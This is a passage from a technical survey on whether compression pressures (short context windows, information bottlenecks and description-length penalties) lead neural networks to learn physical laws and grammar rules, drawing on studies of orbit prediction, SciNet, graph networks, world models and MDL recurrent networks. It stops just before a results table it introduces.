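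A researcher who didn't know the law couldn't find the context length of two by the usual method of choosing the setting that forecasts best. Longer contexts gave lower errors in Liu and colleagues' sweep, so this method would have picked a long context and therefore the ellipse-fitting network. Choosing two requires already knowing either the order of the equation or the force to probe for.

Liu and colleagues attribute the better forecasts to the ellipse's robustness to noise, and the two-position formula shows why. Suppose each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The straight-line part of the formula, $2\,r(t) - r(t - \Delta t)$, then has an error of $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise that worked best in training, this is about 0.22, while gravity moves a planet on the unit circle by only 0.04 in one step. An ellipse fitted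 to a hundred positions averages much of the noise away. Taking readings more often doesn't help the two-position method, because halving the time step cuts gravity's contribution to a quarter without reducing the noise.

This complicates the case for compression. The ellipse-fitting network may compress noisy orbits better overall, because its better forecasts save bits on the data, unless its weights take enough extra bits to describe to cancel the gain. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the description length of either network. Their result shows that removing the past positions that curve-fitting relies on can steer a network towards the force, but not that the network learned the force law because it was the shorter description.

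Ziming Liu, the study's lead author, argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the same work, that no single world model is correct when the task is as narrow as forecasting orbits. People can catch a ball by extrapolating its arc without solving Newton's equations. For anyone who wants a network to learn Newton's laws, he first suggests training on more varied tasks, because continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. Varied tasks would supply evidence that distinguishes orbit fitting from Newton's laws, which a shorter context can't do.

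### When the past matters

Two positions are enough to predict the next one only if they reveal everything that affects it. The simplest case where they don't is when the masses are unknown. From the same two positions on the unit circle, the next horizontal coordinate is 0.9799 if $GM = 1$ and 0.9399 if the sun is twice as heavy ($GM = 2$), and the two positions aren't enough to determine which is right. An exact third position would be enough, but with noise of 0.1, a difference of 0.04 takes many readings to detect. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) train a network on orbits with varying masses, which are not given to it as inputs. They cite Liu and colleagues' work on short contexts but keep a context of 999 coordinate pairs.

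The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a method from statistical physics, describes in general what the past contributes when part of a system is hidden. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) works through the case of linear equations. In its simplest form, an observed quantity $x$ and a hidden one $y$ affect each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx + dy.$$

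Solving the second equation for $y$ and putting the result into the first gives an exact equation for $x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) + bc\int_0^t e^{ds}\, x(t-s)\, ds + b\,e^{dt}\, y(0).$$

In the exponents, $d$ is the coefficient from the second equation. The first term depends on the present, the second on the whole observed past, and the third on the hidden quantity's starting value. If $d = -0.1$, the weight on past values halves about every 6.9 time units. The orbit dataset has a reading every 0.2 time units, so each halving spans about 35 readings, and a context of two leaves out nearly all of them.

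A short context can sometimes be enough even when a quantity is hidden. If the readings are exact, $x$ and its rate of change determine $y$ through the first equation, just as two positions determine a planet's velocity. If the readings are noisy, the rate of change is unreliable, and the model needs a longer history to estimate $y$.

*Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports that models which track only some of a system's variables are inaccurate without a memory term, which accounts for the system's past, even when that term is very small. Researchers have therefore built networks that model this term. The network in *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs* (2024) learns the memory's effect from data on systems that vary in space and time, and *Neural delay differential equations* (2024) approximates it with equations that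 include the system's earlier values.

Some causes also take time to act. The temperature of a shower depends on where the tap was several seconds ago, because the water has to travel along the pipe. A model given only the last second of tap positions and temperatures doesn't have the tap position that causes the next change. It may still predict well while nobody touches the tap, by learning that the temperature usually stays the same. In this case, too short a context pushes the model toward a surface regularity instead of the law.

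### Keeping the history and adding locality

No independent group appears to have repeated the orbit sweep. The closest extension is *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026), which the sweep's lead author wrote with Shaoyang Guo. It studies grids like Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. A rule assigns a next state to each of the 18 possible combinations, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules.

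The network receives eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid that follows a rule absent from its training data, and it has to generate the next eight. If the rule were known, the latest frame would be enough. But the network has to infer the rule from earlier frames, so cutting the context to the latest frame would make the task impossible.

A standard two-layer transformer got all 512 predicted cells right in 25.8% of cases. Guo and Liu then gave each cell's token a copy of the 3 × 3 block around that cell in the previous frame, so that each token contained both a situation and its outcome. The score rose to 99.9%. Making the standard transformer bigger helped less reliably, with average scores of 85.6% for four layers, 37.3% for six and 52.7% for eight.

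To isolate the effect of time, they also varied which frames went into each entry of the network's memory and kept the rest of the network the same. Entries that combined successive frames gave at least 99.8%. Entries built from a single frame gave 87.9% when the network also had information about positions and 15.6% when it didn't.

This change helped a great deal, but it isn't compression pressure, because it gives each token more information. It helped by putting cause and effect next to each other. Cutting an orbit network's context to two positions does the same, because it leaves only the two positions that determine the next one. We therefore can't tell from the orbit sweep whether removing older positions helped by limiting information or by making the relevant pair easy to find. A test that separates the two could keep the full history and give each position a copy of the one before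 it.

The improved network also relied partly on the answer appearing in the eight frames. In a harder test, the frames omitted a situation it needed, so it had to infer the outcome from a regularity that all the rules in the test shared. Its score fell to 73.2%, even though its training had included such cases.

### Short memory in language models

Cognitive scientists have long suggested that people learn language better because they quickly forget exact words, which would force them to find the structure behind the words. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested this in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* by making transformers' attention to earlier tokens fade with distance. The transformers had about 14 million weights. The tests used 10 million words of the kind of text a child might hear, and later 100 million.

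Fading that began immediately made the models slightly worse and caused many spelling errors, because even the pieces of a single word were fading. Fading improved the models when the last ten tokens stayed fully available and only older ones faded. With the smaller training set, the loss fell by 0.0135 and accuracy on a grammar test rose by 1.0 percentage points. With the larger set, the loss fell by 0.0207 and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. These reductions in loss are about as large as the difference between two random starts, but they were consistent when Thamma and Heilbron compared networks with the same start.

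They can't say whether forgetting led the models to more abstract representations. It may just have helped the models learn sooner that nearby words matter most. A model with more data would learn this anyway, and they expect the benefit to shrink as training sets grow. The models also became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

A sharper cut-off did no better on reading times. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restricted attention to windows of two, three or five tokens. All of these models predicted reading times significantly worse than models with full attention. As they point out, the window limits how far back each layer can reach, not the whole network. Information can pass from one token to the next in one layer, then to a later token in the following layer. With four layers, a two-token window reaches four tokens back, so it is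 a looser constraint than a context length of two.

Ziming Liu proposes a mixture for physical models too, in which some attention heads (the parts of a layer that each look up information separately) would work locally, where forces act, and others would cover long stretches to keep the output consistent over time. *Kairos* (2026) describes a similar model for robots and simulated environments. Windows over a few adjacent frames handle fast motion and contact, and a separate pathway keeps a compressed record of the longer history.

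When a model combines windowed attention with another kind of layer, a short window can change what the other layers learn. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.4 billion weights that alternate windowed attention with layers that carry a running memory. Models with shorter windows were better at finding facts far back in a text, probably because they had to learn to use the running memory. But a window of 128 tokens lowered the average score on short tasks to 39.8%, compared with 40.9% for a window of 2,048. Models trained by switching at random between the two lengths did better on both kinds of task than models with ordinary windowed attention.

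## Narrowing the internal representation

A short context limits how much of the past a network receives, whereas a bottleneck lets it receive everything but limits how much can pass through to the output. For example, a network that forecasts a pendulum's motion might receive fifty readings of the pendulum's position but pass on only two or three numbers. Researchers hope these will be the numbers a physicist would choose, such as the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damping.

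### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between an input $X$ and a representation $Z$ is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If a planet is equally likely to be in any of eight sectors of its orbit, the uncertainty is 3 bits. An activation that shows only which half of the orbit the planet is in leaves four sectors, or 2 bits, so it carries 1 bit.

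Naftali Tishby and colleagues used this quantity to define a trade-off in *The information bottleneck method* (2000). If $Y$ is the target, the best representation minimises

$$\beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit the representation keeps about the input, so a larger $\beta$ compresses harder (some papers put $\beta$ on the other term, which reverses its effect). *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that the representation can't carry more information about the target than the input does. The ideal representation therefore keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the target and drops the rest.

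This objective doesn't favour a law, because mutual information doesn't change when $Z$ is rewritten reversibly. If the sun's mass is known, Newton's variables for a planet can be computed from Kepler's and vice versa, so both score equally well under the objective.

Mutual information is also hard to compute for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. In the usual version, training works as follows:

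1. The encoder reads an input $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each component of the code.
2. A random draw produces the code, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. The noise limits how finely each component can encode anything.
3. The decoder reads the code and gives each possible answer a probability $q(y \mid z)$. The prediction loss is $-\ln q(y \mid z)$ for the correct answer.
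4. A penalty measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for this input is from a fixed distribution $r(z)$, called the prior. The prior is usually standard normal in every component.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the total loss is

$$-\ln q(y \mid z) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\big).$$

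Averaged over inputs, the KL term is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, so lowering it limits the information in the code. A component that ignores the input can output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which adds nothing to the KL term. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Keeping such a component lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than $\beta$ times the amount it adds to the KL term. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that when the target is the input itself and $\beta = 1$, the method becomes the variational autoencoder, a widely used generative model.

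### Counting bits and counting variables

A simpler way to narrow a representation is to give a layer only a few components. This limits the number of variables but not the number of bits, because without noise a single real number can hold any amount of information. For example, alternating the digits of 0.27 and 0.81 stores both in the number 0.2871.

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) concludes from this that the information bottleneck is the wrong tool for counting variables. They instead require the decoder to be smooth, which rules out tricks like alternating the digits of two numbers, because the second number jumps from 0.99 to 0 when the code goes from 0.2999 to 0.3000. They prove that with a smooth decoder, the code needs at least as many variables as there are independent ways the data can vary that affect the answers.

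Training determines how many variables the network uses if there is a penalty, but the experimenter has to choose the number if there is a hard limit, as with the context length of two. The experimenter can also try several widths and look for where the error stops falling.

### SciNet

Iten and colleagues imposed both kinds of constraint on their network, SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to answer a question it is given.

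In their pendulum experiment, the network received 50 positions observed over five seconds and had to predict the pendulum's position at a given time up to ten seconds. Only the spring constant (5 to 10 kg/s²) and the damping factor (0.5 to 1 kg/s) varied. The code had three variables and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$. The loss used squared error, so a variable that added 3.8 nats to the KL term had to reduce the squared error by 0.0038 square metres to be worth using. That is equivalent to an error of about 6 centimetres on a swing that started at one metre. After training, the typical error was below 2 centimetres. One variable followed the damping factor almost linearly and another followed the spring constant. The penalty kept the third nearly constant, so the network used two variables for the two parameters that varied.

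A second experiment limited the representation to one variable and used no penalty. In it, a free particle hits another particle that is rotating on a rod. The encoder received five noisy positions of each particle before the collision. The question consisted of five positions of the free particle after the collision and a later time at which to predict the rotating particle's position. The network's prediction error was below 4% of the rod's length, and its one variable followed the total angular momentum.

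That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experimenters' choice of question determined which quantity the bottleneck would keep. Given the free particle's path after the collision, the answer depends on the earlier motion only through the total angular momentum. Any single smooth variable that is enough to answer the question must therefore be a relabelled version of the total angular momentum.

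Iten and colleagues also tried different widths on simulated measurements of quantum bits (qubits). The error fell until the code had two variables for one qubit and six for two qubits, which matches the number of real parameters in the textbook description. When the measurements supplied to the encoder didn't fully determine the state, the error stayed high at every width because, as in Yuan and Liu's examples, the network could not recover information that the data didn't contain.

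In the best-known result, SciNet received the angles of the sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had to predict them in later weeks. It stored combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the sun. The code had two variables for an observation of two numbers, so its width wasn't much of a constraint. A rule that each variable had to change by a fixed amount every week mattered more. Mars sometimes reverses direction as seen from the Earth, which breaks this rule, but both planets advance steadily around the sun because the simulation gave them circular orbits. SciNet had found Copernicus's coordinates, which describe where the planets are without involving a force.

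In all four experiments, the code held quantities that vary between situations, such as a spring constant or an angle. The rule that turns these quantities into an answer was mostly in the decoder's weights, which the bottleneck doesn't limit. Iten and colleagues didn't extract formulas from the encoder and decoder, but left this to future work.

They also assumed that the physical parameters vary independently in the training data. If the damping factor had always been a tenth of the spring constant, one number would have been enough for perfect predictions, and the penalty would have favoured dropping the second. Given a new pendulum with a spring constant of 10 and a damping factor of 0.5, a network that kept only the spring constant would treat the damping factor as 1. It would predict that the swing shrinks to 8% of its starting size after five seconds, when the true figure is 29%. A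 bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the target in training, so here it would discard a variable that matters outside the training distribution.

### Forces as messages

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a bottleneck to find the underlying law. They simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel one another and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. A graph network first computes a message, a list of numbers, for every pair of particles. It then adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second function turns the sum into an acceleration.

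They compared four versions. The standard version had messages of 100 numbers. The bottleneck version's messages had as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, two or three. The other two versions kept 100 numbers but added a penalty, one on the absolute size of the numbers (an L1 penalty) and the other on their KL divergence from a standard normal prior.

A short argument explains why a narrow message should turn out to be a force. Let $\varphi$ be the function that converts summed messages into net force, and ignore the particles' masses. If the network is exact for any number of particles, then for two messages $e_1$ and $e_2$ that stand for forces $f_1$ and $f_2$,

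$$\varphi(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = \varphi(e_1) + \varphi(e_2).$$

This makes $\varphi$ linear. If messages and forces also have the same number of components, $\varphi$ is reversible, so each message is a linear transformation of a force.

Cranmer and colleagues tested this by fitting the most variable message components to linear combinations of the true force components. They then ran symbolic regression on the messages. The table gives the $R^2$ of the linear fit for some of the systems. Its last row gives the number of correct laws found across all eight systems in this comparison.

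| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square attraction, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Inverse-square attraction, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Electric charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Electric charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

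For inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, the bottleneck version's message was close to

$$\frac{m_2}{r^2}\left(0.021\,\frac{\Delta x}{r} - 0.077\,\frac{\Delta y}{r}\right),$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations along two axes, $r$ is the distance and $m_2$ is the mass of the attracting particle. The part in brackets depends only on direction, which leaves a strength proportional to $m_2/r^2$. Symbolic regression on Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had produced nothing like this.

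These networks started with much more information than the orbit network, though. Cranmer and colleagues gave them the true accelerations as targets, while the orbit network received only positions. The design also assumed that influences act between pairs and add up, and the bottleneck version had the number of force components built in. The network still had to split each total acceleration into contributions from pairs and find how these depend on mass and distance.

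It's also not clear that the bottleneck made the network learn something it wouldn't have learned otherwise, although it certainly made the law easier to extract. The standard and bottleneck versions predicted about equally well, with errors of 0.047 and 0.046 for springs in two dimensions. The $R^2$ values measure how well forces predict messages, whereas an ordinary probe tests how well messages predict forces. By the argument above, $\varphi$ should be linear in an accurate standard network too, so a probe that combined all 100 components might have recovered the force. The most variable components could still look nothing like forces, because the output of $\varphi$ need not depend on most directions in a space of 100 dimensions.

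The KL version, which is closest to the variational bottleneck, predicted much worse than the others, with an error of 1.7 for the same springs. It added random noise to every message and used a fairly strong penalty ($\beta = 1$).

Cranmer and colleagues then used the L1 version to predict the density around each clump of dark matter in a simulation, a problem for which nobody knew the right formula. Only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably, and symbolic regression on the network gave a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

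They repeated this with the densest 20% of cases held out as an off-distribution test. The network's error rose from 0.063 in training to 0.142 on the dense cases. The formula extracted from the network had a higher training error, 0.081, but its error rose only to 0.089 on the dense cases. Compressing the messages to a single useful number therefore wasn't enough for the network to extrapolate well. The improvement came from replacing the network's learned functions with a short formula.

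### Adaptive width in world models

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a robot or program can plan by comparing predicted outcomes. Many world models first encode each camera image as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and make their predictions in that form. The right length for this list, called its width, is usually unknown. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* that a wide latent state often made planning worse in an existing model called LeWorldModel, but that narrowing it could also make planning worse.

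The method keeps a wide latent state but trains the model to work from its first few coordinates. For each training sequence, a small network sets how many coordinates to keep, and the rest become zero. The model then has to predict the entire next latent state from those that remain. The early coordinates are kept most often, so useful information tends to collect there. A second term in the loss favours short codes and stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same latent state, which would be very easy to predict.

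In a controlled system with four state variables and eight latent coordinates, linear probing showed that the information about the state was concentrated in the first four coordinates. In four simulated control tasks, the new models reached their goals more often than versions of LeWorldModel with a tuned fixed width, by up to about 7 percentage points. On average, they used 56% fewer coordinates for planning.

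This compression is imposed, and its measurable benefit could have two causes. A shorter latent state may make the dynamics easier to learn. It may also improve the comparison between imagined states and the goal by omitting irrelevant parts of the image. Predictability alone can't identify which parts are relevant, because an irrelevant background that never changes is perfectly predictable. Achituve and colleagues cite earlier work in which such distractions persisted in the representation.

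A world model can also do well at a task despite having learned poor dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the world models LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-jointed arm, without adding any compression. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predicted latent states soon drifted away from the encodings of what really happened. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned about rewards and actions, and planned using only its frozen dynamics. For the pendulum and the cart, with camera images as input, performance fell sharply because the removed parts had been making up for poor predictions.

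LeWorldModel has no such parts to compensate for poor predictions, because it learns without rewards and plans directly with its predictions. Better planning in Achituve and colleagues' version is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that its dynamics model improved than a higher reward would be for TD-MPC2.

### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) reports that a recurrent network needed a bottleneck to generalise to new systems. A recurrent network carries its activations forward from one time step to the next. The network in this study had 500 units with fixed random connections. A trainable bottleneck compressed the units' activity, and a linear readout predicted the next input from the compressed activity.

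The training data came from three systems of equations with three variables each, including the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. A random rotation spread each system's three variables over ten input channels, with some noise. Rajpal and Goodman tested the network on new rotations of the same systems and on three systems that were not in the training data. The network's error was about the same in both tests when it had the bottleneck, but without the bottleneck it fitted the training data and failed both tests.

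The best bottleneck width was ten, the number of input channels. At that width, the activity inside the bottleneck still lay mostly in three dimensions and matched the true variables most closely. A width of three, the number of underlying variables and the obvious choice for someone who knew the equations, did worse. Making the bottleneck wider than ten increased the error only slightly, which suggests that the narrowness itself may not have mattered much. Removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer that the researchers trained by backpropagation (the usual way of adjusting a network's weights), so comparing results with and without it doesn't isolate the effect of width.

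The success on new systems is also weak evidence that the network learned laws. None of its training data came from the equations those systems follow, so it must have relied on something that the old and new systems share, which could be smoothness. If the time step is short, extending the last two positions in a straight line forecasts any smooth motion reasonably well, whatever the equations and however the data are rotated. Rajpal and Goodman tested predictions one step ahead and acknowledge that the network can't generate a longer trajectory by feeding its predictions back in.

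In a follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) measured how compression develops during training. One measure compares how well the bottleneck's activity predicts its own next state with how well the individual units predict it. This measure fell for about ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose. Another measures how little the bottleneck's contents depend on the settings of the random network behind it. It rose from 0.78 to 0.96, and half of that increase came in the first eight epochs.

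They then repeated the training with targets either shuffled in time or taken from another sequence. The first measure still fell but never recovered, while the second still rose to about 0.85. Much of the early compression therefore occurred even without temporal structure to learn. A study needs a control like this to link compression during training to learning a rule.

### Whether networks compress on their own

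The studies described so far built a bottleneck or penalty into the network. An older claim is that ordinary training compresses representations without one. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of this claim. In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that a network would first gain information about its targets and then slowly discard irrelevant information about its inputs, and that this second phase would produce good generalisation. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks.

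Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018, finding that the compression phase could come from the type of nonlinearity, the function that each unit applies to its summed input. The original experiments used tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, researchers sorted the activations into bins. Inputs of 3 and 4 to a tanh unit give 0.995 and 0.999, which fall into the same bin if there are 30 bins across the range. As the weights grow, more activations move close to the ends of the range, and the estimate falls. A unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged still outputs 3 and 4, so the estimate does not fall in this way. Conklin and colleagues also cite work by Ziv Goldfeld and others, who found that networks can generalise without compressing.

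Compression is hard to measure in an ordinary trained network because the network adds no noise. If different inputs always produce even slightly different activations, the activations identify the input completely. Any measured compression then depends on how coarsely the researcher reads the activations. *Compression Through Time* (2026) avoids this problem by studying recurrent networks with a finite number of states, where reliable estimates are possible. Rajpal and Goodman treat the activity as normally distributed, which captures only linear relationships.

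Conklin and colleagues extended the claim to language models. They reduce each activation to a direction, assign it partly to each of a set of random reference directions, and compute the entropy of the result. They then measure how much information the activations contain about the current token (complexity) and the next token (expressivity). The ratio of expressivity to complexity is their measure of how well a model compresses. Their entropy estimate is meant for comparing models on the same 10,000 text samples, and they don't claim it is the true entropy.

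They observed compression but didn't impose it. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and published training checkpoints, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. Complexity then fell while expressivity held steady, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted. The version with 32 billion weights behaved similarly, but the one with 1 billion didn't compress in the later phase and drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. So limiting the capacity of the weights doesn't automatically compress the activations.

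Across 47 open models, the compression ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' rankings. Complexity alone was a weaker predictor (−0.38, with lower complexity going with higher scores), and expressivity alone predicted almost nothing. The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how much information the activations contained about which of two answers people prefer. This fits the point that a representation's usefulness depends on which information it keeps, as well as how much.

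The correlation can't show that compression causes better performance. The 47 models come from six families, and many of them share data and training methods, so better training could improve both compression and performance. The measurements also mostly cover the current token and up to three before it, because longer sequences are too rare to count. The benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and a model can improve on them without learning the rule behind any particular dataset.

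### Memorisation–compression cycles

A stronger test is to impose compression on a language model and compare it with an ordinary one. Yu (2025) did this in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, after observing a small GPT model train on web text in the usual way.

Yu used matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly the token representations are spread over their main directions. An even spread over eight directions gives 3 bits, and a single direction gives 0. The entropy fell unsteadily during ordinary training. At some steps, the weight change that would lower the prediction loss would also lower the entropy, and at others it would raise the entropy. Yu calls this alternation a memorisation–compression cycle, although the switches were irregular.

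Adding the entropy to the loss as a constant penalty often made the representation collapse, with the entropy falling almost to zero and predictions getting worse. Yu therefore minimised the prediction loss alone until it stopped improving, then added the entropy penalty, and removed it when the prediction loss got worse by a set amount or the entropy stopped falling.

On web text, this reduced the entropy of the penalised layers by about 70% on average and lowered the validation loss from 3.31 to 3.15. Because Yu imposed the compression, this is more direct evidence of a benefit than a correlation across trained models. But matrix-based entropy differs from the information measured in the information bottleneck. A representation can use very few directions and still identify every token, since points along a single line can all be different. The result supports using fewer directions, which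 may help for reasons other than discarding information.

Yu also trained a model to multiply numbers of one to three digits and tested it on numbers of four to six digits. Switching the penalty on and off lowered the loss on these longer problems by 35%. Yu presents this as support for a theorem that bounds the error on new data in terms of the entropy of the representation. However, the theorem assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to longer numbers.

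The lower loss means the model gave the correct digits higher probabilities, which it could do without learning to multiply. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. 4,127 × 3,846 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. A model that learned only this rule could predict the last digit for numbers of any length and still get the rest of the product wrong.

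## Penalising the length of the model's description

A bottleneck limits the information that passes through a network's activations, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs is mostly in the weights. To compress the rule itself, researchers add the length of the network's description to the training loss, so that training minimises the MDL total, $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$. Measuring the description's length requires a code that turns any network into a string of bits.

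### Writing a network as bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed such a code for small recurrent networks of any shape, and Abudy and colleagues later adopted it. The string begins with the number of units. For each unit it then lists the activation function (the function the unit applies to its summed input), the bias (a constant added to that input) and the outgoing connections. For each connection it gives the target unit, the weight, and one bit for whether the signal arrives immediately or at the next time step. An activation function adds no bits to the length if it passes the input on unchanged, 4 bits if it replaces negative inputs with zero, and 8 bits if it is a step from 0 to 1.

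The code writes every weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. To mark where each of these two whole numbers ends, it writes a one for each of the number's binary digits, then a zero, then the digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes 1110101. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, give the example of 2/5, which takes 13 bits. By the same scheme, 1/10 also takes 13 bits, while Abudy and colleagues' smaller but more precise weight, 1117/50,000, takes 57.

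### What L1 and L2 penalties miss

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed that the L2 penalty, from which weight decay comes, is itself a description length under a crude code. The code assumes that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it records every weight in steps of the same small width $t$. A weight $w$ then costs, in nats,

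$$-\ln t + \ln\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big) + \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the last term depends on the weight, so minimising the total length means minimising the sum of squares. Every weight is encoded to the same precision, even if it needs less. A weight of 0.5 that could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the output takes as many bits as one that has to be exactly 0.5. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits".

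A weight can also hide information in its decimal places. Lan and colleagues cite a formula by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag that stores a list of zeros and ones of any length in a single number below 1. Each entry $w_i$ contributes $(2w_i + 1)/4^i$, so the list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. A longer list adds decimal places, but its L1 or L2 penalty is still smaller than that of a weight of exactly 1. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss) would probably never find such weights.

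A network can also misuse precision in a more ordinary way, by copying accidents of the training sample. Suppose a string has a 0.3 probability of ending at each step, but 500 training strings happen to contain 1,724 steps, so the observed rate is only 29%. Storing 29/100 instead of 3/10 shortens the encoding of the training data by about 0.6 bits, but the fraction code needs 12 more bits for the weight, so the MDL total is lower with the true value. The L1 and L2 penalties are both smaller for 0.29 than for 0.3, so they don't favour the true value.

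### Searching for short networks

Gradient descent can't use the fraction code because a small change in a weight can abruptly change the length of its code. Moving a weight from 1/2 to 0.501 lengthens its code from 9 bits to 41. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, starting with 125,000 random networks without hidden units. The algorithm repeatedly compared two networks and replaced the one whose total description was longer with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight, a bias or an activation function.

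They tested the method on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The language $a^n b^n$ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads one symbol at a time and outputs probabilities for the next one, so after the first b it has to track how many b's remain.

Given 500 strings with $n$ up to 22, the search found a network with one hidden unit that adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. This is a mechanistic representation of the rule, because the network stores the count internally and its output depends on it. The network was small enough for Lan and colleagues to trace every value and prove that its probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every $n$. They also proved that a network trained on sums of numbers up to 20 correctly adds binary numbers of any size. The best of 84 configurations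 of ordinary recurrent networks reached 79.4% on the addition test.

The search failed on *Dyck-2*, the language of correctly nested parentheses and brackets. A network for this language needs a stack, which records which brackets are open and in what order. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand, and with 20,000 training strings its total description length was 147,804 bits. The best network from the search took 148,497 bits and made mistakes. The objective ranked the two networks correctly, but the search never found the better one. Lan and colleagues suggest that a half-built stack is useless, so no series of small improvements leads to a complete one.

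*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) compared networks trained this way with LSTMs, recurrent networks that have a built-in memory. The MDL networks generalised significantly better from small training sets.

### Starting from a correct network

When training produces a wrong network, the cause may be the objective or the optimiser. One way to find out which is to start from a correct network and check whether other networks give the objective a lower value.

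Lan and colleagues did this with an LSTM for $a^n b^n$. They set its weights by hand, and it handled every string up to $n = 1{,}500$. Their best trained LSTM first failed at $n = 73$, just past the longest string in the validation set. They then shifted the hand-set weights in random directions and computed each objective on a grid of nearby networks. The correct network was at a minimum when the penalty was description length, but not with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. The grid covers only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weight changes, so it can show that a network isn't at a minimum but can't prove that it is.

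Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages. Besides $a^n b^n$ and Dyck-2, they used $a^n b^n c^n$, Dyck-1 (nested parentheses only), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they put one copy of a correct network into the starting population of a genetic search. They ran the search with a penalty on description length, an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. When there was no penalty, they capped each network's description at three times the length of the correct network's.

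The test sets contain every string up to a length limit, weighted by its probability in the language. The table shows, as a percentage, how many more bits per string each final network needed than the best possible predictor.

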